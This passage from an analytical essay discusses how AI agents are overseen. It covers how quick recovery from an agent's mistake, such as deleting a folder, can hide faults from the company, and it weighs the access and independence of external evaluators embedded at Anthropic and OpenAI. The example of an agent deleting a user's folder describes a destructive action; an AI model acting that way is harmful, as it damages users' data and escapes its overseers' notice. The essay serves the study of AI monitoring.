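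Easy recovery can weaken the claim that supervised deployment reveals an agent's faults. A user who restores a deleted folder in ten seconds has little reason to report the deletion, so the company may never learn of a fault that would be serious where there is no backup. Recording each recovery and asking why the user needed it would help the company learn about such faults.

### Evaluators inside the companies

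Companies hold most of the evidence about how their agents are supervised, and two of them have recently let outsiders see more of it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

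OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

These restrictions limit what readers can check. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its conclusion, and there is some value in knowing that an outsider has seen the evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the parts they cannot see.

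Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers to demand records, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that depends on continued access may hesitate to publish harsh findings. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged this pressure.

Embedded evaluators can check a company's numbers, although they do not help users notice bad commands and are too few to read millions of sessions. An evaluator could ask Anthropic how many sessions its safety systems flagged under manual approval and how many with the automated reviewer, then publish both totals without revealing anything about a customer. The totals would show whether flagging alone could explain the difference between 6.3% and 2.4%.
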